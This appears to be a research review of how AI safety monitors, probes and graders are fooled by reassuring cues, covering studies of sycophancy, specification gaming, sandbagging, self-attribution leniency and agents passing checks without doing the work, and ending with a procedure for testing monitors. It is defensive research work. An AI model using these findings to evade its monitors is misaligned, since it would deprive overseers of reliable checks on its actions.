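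A monitor can train on its own labels. Martin and Roger had a model label transcripts after reasoning about them, trained it to give those labels in one token, and repeated this five times. The result performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels. This saves effort, but if the original model mistakes a reassuring cue for evidence of safety, its labels will probably repeat that mistake.

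### Two ways to ignore the prompt

The training also caused two failures, both because the monitor inferred its task from the training data instead of the prompt. In what Martin and Roger call overflowing, the monitor applied the trained rule too widely. For example, a monitor trained to answer whether a conversation involved a cyberattack also flagged chemical harm and misinformation. In sticking, the monitor ignored a new question about familiar material, as did the model that kept reporting harm when asked whether the user was French.

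Zhou and colleagues made GPT-4o mini much less sensitive to false refusals by telling it to look only at content, but they had not fine-tuned it as a monitor. This simple fix could fail on a fine-tuned monitor, which might keep applying the rule it learned, including any trust in a reassuring cue, despite the new instructions.

Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. The order of training matters because a verdict contributes one token to the training loss, while an ordinary answer contributes thousands. In one test, Martin and Roger combined 3,000 verdicts with 200,000 ordinary answers that averaged 4,000 tokens, so verdicts made up about one token in 267,000. Shuffling the two together diluted the monitor's training. Training on the verdicts first and then on the ordinary answers worked about as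 well as training on the verdicts alone. Giving each verdict 125 times as much weight in the loss also helped.

These experiments show that instruction training makes a monitor more responsive to a new question. They didn't test whether the training also makes a monitor stop relying on a cue when told to.

### Misses and false alarms

A developer who fine-tunes a monitor also needs to know whether it will catch kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training data. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one contains misbehaviour.

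The pairs cover three kinds of misbehaviour. Safety violations include insecure code and harmful answers. In this benchmark, sycophancy means that a model abandoned a correct answer because of a misleading hint in the request. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how a task is checked instead of doing the task as intended.

Across 22 models used as monitors, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). The line that best fits the results is

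false alarm rate = 0.49 − 0.42 × miss rate

On this line, a monitor that misses 20% of misbehaviour falsely flags about 41% of good responses, and one that misses 60% flags about 24%. Both false-alarm rates are far above the 1% that Karne allowed for guards. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, because many of the good responses here answer requests that contain a misleading hint or a tempting loophole.

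Part of this trade-off reflects how readily each model flags anything. Yes-or-no verdicts give only one pair of miss and false-alarm rates per monitor, so a lenient monitor and a strict one may be equally good at telling the two kinds of response apart. But some monitors were worse than others on both measures, and those differences do reflect ability.

Requiring the monitor to quote evidence of misbehaviour reduced misses on safety violations but sharply increased false alarms, apparently because it encouraged monitors to read too much into innocent passages. The requirement helped little with sycophancy, perhaps because no single quotation captures signs that are spread through a response. In *OPD Before RL*, by contrast, graders had to quote evidence before giving credit, which made approval harder to get.

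Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small monitor, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 153,581 examples of safety violations and sycophancy. They left out specification gaming to see whether the training would transfer to it.

| Test material | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations in code | 59% | 0% | 29% | 2% |
| Safety violations in answers | 17% | 12% | 51% | 17% |
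| Sycophancy in answers | 54% | 17% | 5% | 16% |
| Sycophancy in reasoning | 62% | 17% | 6% | 25% |
| Specification gaming in code | 49% | 70% | 35% | 7% |
| Specification gaming in answers | 33% | 35% | 11% | 2% |

After training, the monitor was much better at catching most of the misbehaviour it had trained on, but it missed more gaming in code. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't transfer reliably. However, false alarms on gaming in code fell by 28 points while misses rose by 21, so the training may have raised the monitor's threshold for flagging code rather than made it worse at distinguishing gaming from legitimate code. Lowering the threshold might catch some of the missed cases, but yes-or-no verdicts aren't enough to estimate how many.

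Narrower training gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. A monitor trained only on safety violations in code missed none of them in the test, but its misses on gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. False alarms there fell by fewer percentage points, from 35% to 6%. In its training data, code without a security flaw was always harmless, so the monitor may have learned to pass any code that lacked such a flaw, including code that cheated in some other way.

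Training only on sycophantic answers had the opposite effect. The monitor missed at most 21% of any kind of misbehaviour but flagged 64% to 93% of good responses. A developer who looked only at its misses would have thought the training transferred very well.

### Authorship as a reassuring cue

Developers often ask the model that wrote a piece of code to review it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in the conversation as their own. They changed only where the action appeared. In the baseline, the model saw it in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other two formats, the model wrote the action and then rated it, either in the same response or in reply to a follow-up question.

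For code, they could check the ratings against the project's own tests. When the model rated the code in a new conversation, its ratings separated passing code from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code appeared as the model's earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same response.

AUROC fell because the model raised its ratings of failing code more than those of passing code. The effect on decisions can be large. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it was presented as their own. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Shifts towards harsher ratings also occurred, but were 5 to 10 times rarer.

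The leniency came from the structure of the conversation, not from telling the model it had written the code. When Khullar and colleagues kept the code in a user's message and changed only its stated author, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale. The leniency was strongest when the model had actually written the code, and more reasoning before the rating didn't consistently reduce it.

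A standard test set can easily miss this fault because it usually contains work by other models or people. When a model rated another model's code, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the code appeared as the rating model's own turn. A developer who tested the monitor only on others' work would overestimate how accurately it rates its own and might set the wrong threshold.

The leniency resembles collusion, in which copies of a model deliberately let each other's misbehaviour through. But it occurred in models that were very unlikely to be scheming, so leniency alone is poor evidence of collusion. The effect varied between models and tasks. The tests were short and simple, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a long session.

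Unlike an apology, this cue is under the control of the operator, who decides how to present an action to the monitor. Copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation avoids the problem. But the operator can then reuse less of the agent's earlier computation, and that reuse is one reason developers use follow-up questions.

### What a probe learns from

A probe reads a model's activations instead of judging its text, so it might seem harder to mislead with words. But training a probe involves many of the same risks as training a text classifier. The developer collects texts with labels, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. Each token j produces a list of numbers, xⱼ. The simplest probe has one weight for each number in the list and averages the weighted sums over all n tokens:

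score = (1/n) · Σ w · xⱼ

A constant b and the same formula that turned log odds into a probability earlier give p = 1 / (1 + e^−(score + b)). Training then chooses w and b to minimise

−ℓ · ln p − (1 − ℓ) · ln(1 − p)

averaged over the texts, where the label ℓ is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. This loss is small when p is close to the label. The model itself doesn't change, and because it computes its activations anyway, the probe costs very little to run.

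Training favours any pattern in the activations that separates the two sets of texts. If the harmful texts openly describe the behaviour, the probe may detect the description instead of the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested for this with sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. Removing instructions to behave in these ways, or reasoning in which the model mentioned doing so, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

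The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever announcing it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74. The training could also have changed how the models represent the behaviour, so missing text may not explain the whole difference. Removing text from the ordinary tests avoids this problem, and the probes' scores dropped there too.

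*The Illusion of Intent* found that probes for malicious requests depended even more on words. Deleting the most predictive words reduced AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. At that score, the probe ranked most harmless requests above most harmful ones, so the activations still contained information that separated the two, but the probe's ranking was reversed. The result is strong evidence that the probes relied on those words, but it doesn't show that the activations contain nothing about intent.

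Monitors can also use format as a shortcut. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that these probes mostly responded to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and were unreliable on free-form prompts. Mild wording had a similar effect on the harmful-request probes that Karne tested.

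One partial fix is to train on pairs of examples that use the same vocabulary but differ in intent, like the edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues. In a small pilot in *The Illusion of Intent*, this training substantially improved results on new pairs of the same kind.

### Missing evidence and added reassurance

Removing an announcement of harmful behaviour removes evidence of harm, whereas adding a reassuring cue leaves that evidence in place but may outweigh it. A probe that handles one of these changes well can still fail on the other. Suppose ten of a text's 100 tokens announce a harmful behaviour and score 5 each, the rest score 0, and the probe flags the text if its average score exceeds 0.3.

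| Change to the text | Average score | Result | Highest token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50/100 = 0.50 | flag | 5 |
| Announcement removed | 0/90 = 0 | pass | 0 |
| 20 neutral tokens added | 50/120 = 0.42 | flag | 5 |
| 20 reassuring tokens added, at −1 each | 30/120 = 0.25 | pass | 5 |
| 900 neutral tokens added | 50/1,000 = 0.05 | pass | 5 |

The two studies of missing text correspond to the second row. They show that a probe may have nothing to detect when a policy doesn't state what it is doing. Neither study added a claim of good behaviour, so they don't show whether the probe would respond to one.

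The two problems also need different fixes. If the probe depends on announcements, the developer needs training examples of the behaviour without announcements. If a reassuring phrase lowers the probe's score, the developer needs harmful examples that contain the phrase. In this example, using the highest score, as in the last column, protects against both neutral and reassuring additions, but it doesn't help when the evidence the probe detects is absent.

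The example also assumes that added text leaves the other tokens' scores unchanged. In most language models, this is true only for text added after those tokens, because each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. A reassuring statement near the start of a transcript could therefore lower the score of a harmful command that follows, even if the probe takes the maximum token score.

### Combining scores over a long input

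The problem in the last row of the table arises in practice when a probe trained on short texts is applied to very long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues studied this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and the company used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The probes in the study were designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of these probes on short prompts and tested them on harmful requests surrounded by harmless code, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

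In a prompt that long, an ordinary average dilutes a harmful request almost to nothing. An attention probe is designed to solve this by giving more weight to the tokens that matter. Each token's weight in the average is e raised to a learned relevance score. But a very long prompt can dilute this weighted average too. If a harmful token has a relevance score of 5, its weight is e⁵, or about 148. If each harmless token has a weight of 1, the harmful token receives 13% of the total weight among 1,000 harmless tokens, but less than 0.02% among 900,000.

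Taking the maximum prevents this dilution but leads to more false alarms on long texts. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a compromise that takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. A single odd token has less influence than it would with a plain maximum, and harmless text outside the ten tokens can't dilute the score.

| How the monitor combines its evidence | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
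|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest moving average that favours recent tokens | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest token scores, used only after training | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest token scores, used in training too | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
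| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The ordinary average missed only 13.7% of short attacks, and the attention-weighted average missed 10.0%. The long test used different harmful requests, so the comparison isn't a strict insertion test, but that difference is unlikely to explain why the miss rates rose by nearly 80 points or more.

The ten-token method came close to matching training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. The false positive rates in the table differ because Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on separate data, counting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses. At a fixed false positive rate, the methods that take the highest token score would probably miss more.

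Text added after a harmful passage can't lower the ten-token score, but text added before or within the passage can. The chosen probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised within a narrative, which shows that a probe can resist dilution and still miss disguised attacks.

To improve accuracy further, the researchers combined a probe with a language model. The probe lets through prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. But if a reassuring cue makes the probe give a harmful prompt a low score, the language model won't check that prompt unless the operator also sends the model a sample of low-scoring prompts.

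These probes read users' prompts, and Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's own output to future work. The results therefore show how to keep harmless material from hiding a harmful request, but not how a probe would respond to an agent that vouched for its own actions.

### Published insertion tests and the gaps between them

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how an agent's account of its work affects a monitor. It changed the stated reasoning in 800 records of web agents and kept every action and screenshot the same. Nine judges decided whether each agent had completed its task. The study's false positive rate is the share of failed tasks that a judge accepted as successes.

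False claims about progress had the largest effect, raising GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27 points. Changes in tone alone had smaller effects, typically 5 to 10 points. Judges that interpreted the screenshots well tended to be more robust. As with the judges of apologies, accuracy on unaltered records was a poor predictor of robustness, since judges with similar accuracy differed widely in how much the altered reasoning affected their verdicts.

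Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. However, judges that resisted the false claims better also tended to recognise fewer real successes. The study measured whether judges could tell success from failure, which is close to the task of a control monitor but doesn't involve sabotage.

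In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) studied runs in which a coding agent passed a task's automatic check without doing the intended work. In about 77% of these runs, the agent's actions revealed this. For the other 23%, the monitor depended on the agent's stated reasoning, and altering that reasoning made the monitor miss nearly all of them.

Pooling all the runs hides most of this failure. If recall falls by 92 points on 23% of the runs and stays the same on the rest, overall recall falls by only about 21 points. Shiromani and Richter measured a 25-point drop on a random sample. They recommend reporting recall separately for the cases a monitor can't catch from actions alone. An operator can find these cases by running the monitor once with the agent's reasoning and once without it.

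Stricter instructions recovered little of the lost recall. Of the defences tested, only information from outside the transcript helped much. This supports relying on test results that the operator's own system records.

Shiromani and Richter also looked for the problem in live agents. They told three agents to cheat but gave them no feedback from the monitor. When calibrated on each model's honest work, the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating. Agents trained against the monitor might still learn to evade it.

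Both studies replaced an agent's reasoning instead of adding to it, so a lower suspicion score could come from lost evidence, new reassurance, or both. The example of the 100-token text separates these two effects.

Martin and Roger inserted passages designed to get past a classifier into the messages of agents in their control transcripts. The untrained monitor was very vulnerable to these passages. Training it on cyberattack conversations with similar passages in the user's messages made it more robust, even though the subject and position of the passages were different. The gain depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. At a well-chosen rate, training without such passages worked nearly as well. But the passages were deliberate attacks on the monitor, so the result may not apply to an ordinary statement that the agent has checked its work.

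Brown and colleagues used a note about an expert's review, which is closer to such a statement, and compared it with neutral text. But their judges assessed whether finished work was correct, not whether an agent had sabotaged it.

A brief search in December 2026 found no published test that adds an ordinary reassuring statement to otherwise unchanged records of sabotage and compares its effect with that of neutral text of the same length. The search also found no such test for probes that read a policy's own output.

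Existing data would be enough for such a test. Each pair in *AutoMonitor-Bench* contains a good and a bad response to the same request, so a tester could add the same statement to both and check whether the monitor still tells them apart at its deployment threshold. For a probe, the tester should try the statement both before and after the harmful part, because it can change the harmful part's activations only if it comes first.

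## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cue in each of the six cases. Its fifth column shows whether the cue outweighed signs of harm that were still there or took the place of something missing.

| Monitor | Cue | Why it went with safety | Who added it | Effect on the evidence | How researchers measured reliance | Repair and its price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
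| Skin-cancer classifier | Coloured patch beside the lesion | Only benign photographs in the archive had one | Researchers | Outweighed signs of cancer | Pasted patches into cancer images and painted them out of benign ones | Painting patches out of the training images; slightly fewer cancers caught, and patches still hid many |
| Spam and malware filters | Harmless words or code | Common in legitimate mail and programs | Spammers and malware authors | Outweighed signs of harm | Added content to items the filter had caught | Monotone score; 13 points less malware detected in one test, F1 a fifth lower in another |
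| Safety judges | Apology before a harmful answer | Models often apologise when they decline | Researchers | Outweighed the harmful text | Compared verdicts with and without the apology | Instruction to grade only content; perhaps a few more false positives |
| Safety guards | Indirect wording | Harmful training requests were mostly direct or blunt | Researchers; users could do the same | Removed bluntness, which the guards treated as a sign of harm | Scored three wordings of each request | Rewriting harmful and harmless training requests; more false positives on harmless prompts with words like "kill" |
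| Graders used in training | Solution openings and claims of correctness | Good answers often contain them | The policy, through training | Stood in for missing content | Graded empty answers, and regraded claims without credit | Truncated answers as counterexamples; half a point of accuracy on one test |
| Monitors of agents | False claims of progress | Honest agents report progress too | Researchers | Unclear, because the claims replaced reasoning that may have revealed failure | Rewrote the agent's reasoning and kept its actions | Information from outside the transcript, which the operator has to collect |

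In most of these cases, the cue was associated with good outcomes in the data, so accuracy tests don't reveal that the monitor relies on it. The association may also help a policy discover the cue. Wang and colleagues, who planted bonuses for particular features in a judge, examined the first 60 training steps, before the policy had exploited any of the bonuses. For each bonus, they divided the odds that a successful answer had the rewarded feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation of features with ratios of 0.53, 0.86 and 1.09 began at steps 478, 301 and 116. On health questions, exploitation of features with ratios of 0.57, 0.91 and 1.02 began at steps 460, 91 and 68. Higher ratios went with earlier exploitation on both sets of tasks, though there were only six runs. A likely reason is that training rewards a feature along with the good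 work it accompanies. If so, a policy will find the most informative cues first.

The evidence that monitors rely on cues is much stronger than the evidence that policies exploit them. Spammers and malware authors deliberately exploited filters, and policies learned through reward to exploit graders. In the other four cases, researchers made the changes themselves.

How a cue affects the evidence determines which repairs can work. With a monotone score, added reassurance can't cancel signs of harm, but an empty answer contains no such signs, so a grader has to look for the missing content. A monotone score also doesn't help with indirect wording, because the rewrite removes some of the evidence. The drawbacks in the last column were measured on different data and in different ways, so they can't be used to rank the repairs.

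### Why some reassurance deserves trust

An employer can't directly observe how capable a job applicant is. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, developed a model of how a signal, such as a qualification, can carry that information. Macmillan's *16.4 Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, a textbook chapter, gives the main condition: sending the signal must cost some types of sender less than others. If approval is worth V to everyone, the signal separates good senders from bad ones when

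cost to the good type < V < cost to the bad type

Suppose 80 of 100 coding agents are careful and write working code, and the other 20 are careless and write code that fails. Approval is worth 10 units of effort to each agent. The last column shows what share of the code works among the agents that supply each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Cost to a careful agent | Cost to a careless agent | Who supplies it | Working code |
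|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes that the tests passed | 0.1 | 0.1 | Everyone | 80% |
| The monitor fetches a log of passed tests | 2 | 15 | Careful agents | 100% |
| The same, but the agent can edit the tests | 2 | 3 | Everyone | 80% |

Writing the sentence takes careful and careless agents the same effort, so both write it and the monitor can't use it to tell them apart. The fetched log does help, because a careless agent would have to repair its code to pass, which takes more effort than approval is worth. The third row shows that this depends on the easiest way to produce the signal. If an agent can weaken the tests for 3 units of effort, fetching the log independently doesn't help.

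If approval were worth 20, careless agents would also spend 15 to pass tests they couldn't edit. The log would no longer distinguish them from careful agents, but this would do no harm because all the code would work.

A signal can also screen out one kind of bad sender but not another. An agent that hides a backdoor in otherwise working code can pass the same tests for about 2 units, just as a careful agent can. The log is then good evidence that the code works but almost no evidence of whether the agent sabotaged it.

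A trained policy does not necessarily weigh how hard a claim is to make the way a job applicant does, but most policies can write "the tests passed" without any special training.

Even an honest signal may use more resources than it is worth, as Autor points out in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, a lecture note on Spence's model. If 99 of 100 agents are careful and each uses 2 units of resources on tests, together they use 198 units to expose one bad piece of code. That is worthwhile only if approving the bad code would do more than 198 units of harm.

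Operators can reduce this expense by checking only some claims. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as an option that earlier work has neglected. Suppose a false claim gains 10 if nobody checks it and loses 40 if someone does. If the operator checks a share q of claims, the expected gain from lying is

10 · (1 − q) − 40 · q = 10 − 50q

A false claim has a negative expected payoff for the policy once the operator checks more than 20% of claims. But this deters false claims only if the penalty affects the policy's behaviour, for instance through further training. Otherwise, the audit catches the false claims it samples but doesn't discourage others.

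### When the policy responds to the monitor

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, ask how to choose a classifier when the people it classifies will respond to it. In their example, a school notices that children do better if their parents own many books. If the school uses this to decide admissions, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

They model the problem as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A second player, Contestant, sees the classifier and can pay to change an item before Jury judges it. Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The final verdict on an item x is therefore

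max f(y), over all versions y that cost less than 2 to reach from x

Each item gets the most lenient verdict among the versions its author is able to produce. An insertion test checks part of this for a monitor by testing whether an easily produced version of a harmful output would pass.

Jury wants the final verdict to match what the original item deserved. Suppose a book costs 0.02 and the school wants families that originally owned more than 50 books. A family can afford up to 99 extra books, so the school can require 150, which only families that started with 51 or more can reach. The school gets the families it wants, but many of them have to buy books they don't need.

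Hardt and colleagues give an efficient learning method for costs of this kind, with accuracy close to the best possible. They also prove that finding a near-optimal classifier can be computationally intractable for more general costs.

Raising the requirement works only if the feature is hard for the policy to add. A policy can add a hundred sentences almost as easily as one, so the monitor can't set a level that only safe outputs will reach. If such sentences can lower the score enough to pass a harmful output, the policy can always add them.

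Features that an attacker can't change without undermining the attack are more useful. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their model assumes that some changes hurt the spammer, such as removing a link to malicious software, which defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when spammers made few changes and the model was substantially wrong about how much each change would hurt them. Combining the two classifiers often gave a good balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

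An operator might instead try to keep the monitor secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that details can leak and that outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. A policy trained against a monitor gets thousands of those decisions as rewards.

Their game treats every response as gaming, but some responses are desirable. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define gaming as a change that alters the classifier's verdict but not the true label. Improvement alters the label as well. In their example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, applicants who respond become better engineers. If skilled people merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions make applicants look better without improving them. They measure the difference as

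improvement = average true label after people respond − average true label before

All the cues in the table can be gamed, since a patch doesn't cure a cancer and an apology doesn't remove the harmful text after it. But rewarding a feature can encourage improvement even if the feature doesn't cause the desired quality. Miller and colleagues show that this can happen when changing the feature together with its cause is easier than changing the feature alone. For example, passing a test doesn't make code correct, but rewarding test results encourages correct code if repairing the code is the easiest way to pass.

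Designing classifiers that encourage improvement is provably at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. A developer therefore can't generally tell from labelled outputs whether rewarding reports of completed checks will produce more checks or only more reports. A more direct approach is to train a policy with that reward and count the checks in the system's own records.

### Three ways to treat evidence of safety

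A developer can refuse to count evidence of safety, count it only after independent verification, or count it after balancing the training data. The first two options resemble the routes to a robust detector that Gimenez and colleagues identify, which are to use a monotone classifier on features that an attacker can only increase, or any classifier on features that an attacker finds hard to change.

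The best argument for ignoring all benign evidence, as the monotone malware detector built by Herzog and colleagues does, is that it protects against reassuring cues nobody has thought of. The main drawback is that the monitor also ignores genuine evidence of safety, such as words showing that a threat comes from a novel.

Graders can't follow this rule completely because they have to reward good content, but they can refuse credit for claims about that content. Mahmoud and colleagues describe earlier work in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to win over graders, and the researchers proposed adding criteria against this to the rubric. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest, but didn't test, asking safety judges whether an answer contains a specific harm, such as misinformation, instead of which of two answers is safer.

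Counting only verified evidence keeps the information that a harmful policy can't easily imitate. It also removes credit for unsupported claims. In *OPD Before RL* by Wang and colleagues, that credit made up about half of the self-certifying policy's score. The main drawback is the work of building and running the checks, and many claims have no available check. For example, an operator can confirm that a test ran, but usually can't confirm that a user wants dangerous information for a course.

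The parts of the record a monitor reads also matter. Ferrao and Kumar's "action-only" monitors don't read the agent's private reasoning or activations, which may become unreliable in future models. But they do read the agent's messages to the user, so an agent could still show them unverified claims. An operator who wants to count only verified evidence would have to remove those claims or train the monitor to ignore them.

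Balancing the training data works even for cues that nobody can separate from the content. A developer can't delete the tone from a request, but can train the monitor on harmful and harmless requests in the same tone. In the earlier worked example, the developer could add the cue to 700 more harmful outputs, so that it appeared in 800 outputs in each group and no longer changed the odds by itself. The monitor could still use the cue in combination with other evidence, which a monotone score wouldn't allow.

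The main drawback of balancing is that it covers only the features someone has balanced, and the edits can create new shortcuts. Karne found one such shortcut when only the harmful requests had indirect versions. Nauta and colleagues raise a similar concern about painting over coloured patches, because a classifier could learn to associate traces of the painting with benign lesions. They saw little sign of this, but suggest that developers could prevent it by also repainting random areas of the training images.

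The three approaches suit different kinds of evidence, and a single system can use them all. An agent's statements about its own work are easy to produce and easy to identify, so a monitor loses little by ignoring them. Test results, approvals and file histories are worth counting if the monitor gets them from a source that the agent can't alter. Tone and context are part of the content, so balancing is usually the only practical choice.

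### A procedure for testing a monitor

The methods in the six cases can be combined into a procedure with five steps.

1. List candidate cues. Count how often each phrase, format and style appears in the monitor's harmful and harmless training examples, and in the policy's ordinary outputs. Start with cues that the policy already produces often and that appear mostly under the "safe" label. Then train a copy of the monitor with a planted cue, to check that the procedure would find it. *ICON decomposition* used planted cues in its audit of skin classifiers, which covered seven natural artefacts and two that the researchers had inserted. They first removed the 795 images that already contained one of the planted artefacts, so that they could control how common it was.

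2. Insert each cue into a fixed set of harmful items that the monitor flags. Make a second copy of each item with neutral text of the same length in the same place. Try positions before and after the harmful part. Include harmless items as well, because a cue might make the monitor more suspicious of them. For tone, rewrite the item and have people check that its meaning hasn't changed.

3. Score every version at the deployed threshold. Count the harmful items that pass with the cue and subtract those that pass with the neutral text. Score the unchanged items more than once to see how much verdicts vary anyway. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between identical runs, even at the setting that should minimise randomness.

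4. Repair the monitor, but keep some cues out of retraining. If ten cues work, for instance, train against seven and test on all ten. A monitor that resists only the seven has learned a list. Zhao and colleagues went further and kept out every cue they tested. The tester should also keep some items out, including every version of them, as Karne did with the requests. After retraining, set the threshold again and measure recall on unaltered harmful items and false positives on harmless ones. A second collection of harmless items is a useful check, because a threshold that suits one collection may not suit another.

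5. Repeat the test on outputs from the current policy. Herzog and colleagues note that malware and harmless programs both change over time, and that tests which ignore this overestimate a detector's performance. Policies can change faster. When a policy trains against the monitor, the 20-step interval between checks in *Rubric Dropout* by Yang and colleagues is a reasonable model. In deployment, the operator should repeat the test after any change to the policy, the monitor or its instructions.

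For the last step, Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted bonuses offer a way to date the start of exploitation. They counted exploitation as having started when two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the reward with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers that had the rewarded feature. A developer outside such an experiment doesn't have a reward free of the bias, but can use a stronger judge's score in its place. Requiring both signals helps rule out a harmless change in style, which would only make a feature more common, and a general disagreement between judges, which would only widen the gap.

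The size of the test limits what a pass can show. To be 95% confident that a cue works less than 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 independent items with that cue, none of which gets through. The same limit applies to the harmless examples used to set a threshold. The 95% confidence is for each cue separately, so a test of 20 cues has more chances to miss a problem than a test of one.

A pass also applies only to harmful items that the monitor already flags, so the tester has to report ordinary recall alongside the result.

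A monitor that passes a test on a list of cues could still be misled by cues missing from the list, or by combinations of cues that have no effect separately. Ten cues form 45 pairs, and testing every larger combination soon becomes impractical. Testing the monitor on cues kept out of its retraining gives some indication of how it handles unfamiliar ones. But the same person usually chose both sets of cues, so the two sets may resemble each other more than they resemble the cues a policy would find.

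Inserting a reassuring cue leaves the original content in place, so passing this test doesn't show how the monitor would handle missing content. Testing that requires items with the essential part removed. Fixed insertions also can't reproduce a policy that adjusts to the monitor's verdicts, so a developer who plans to use the monitor as a reward needs a long trial training run as well.
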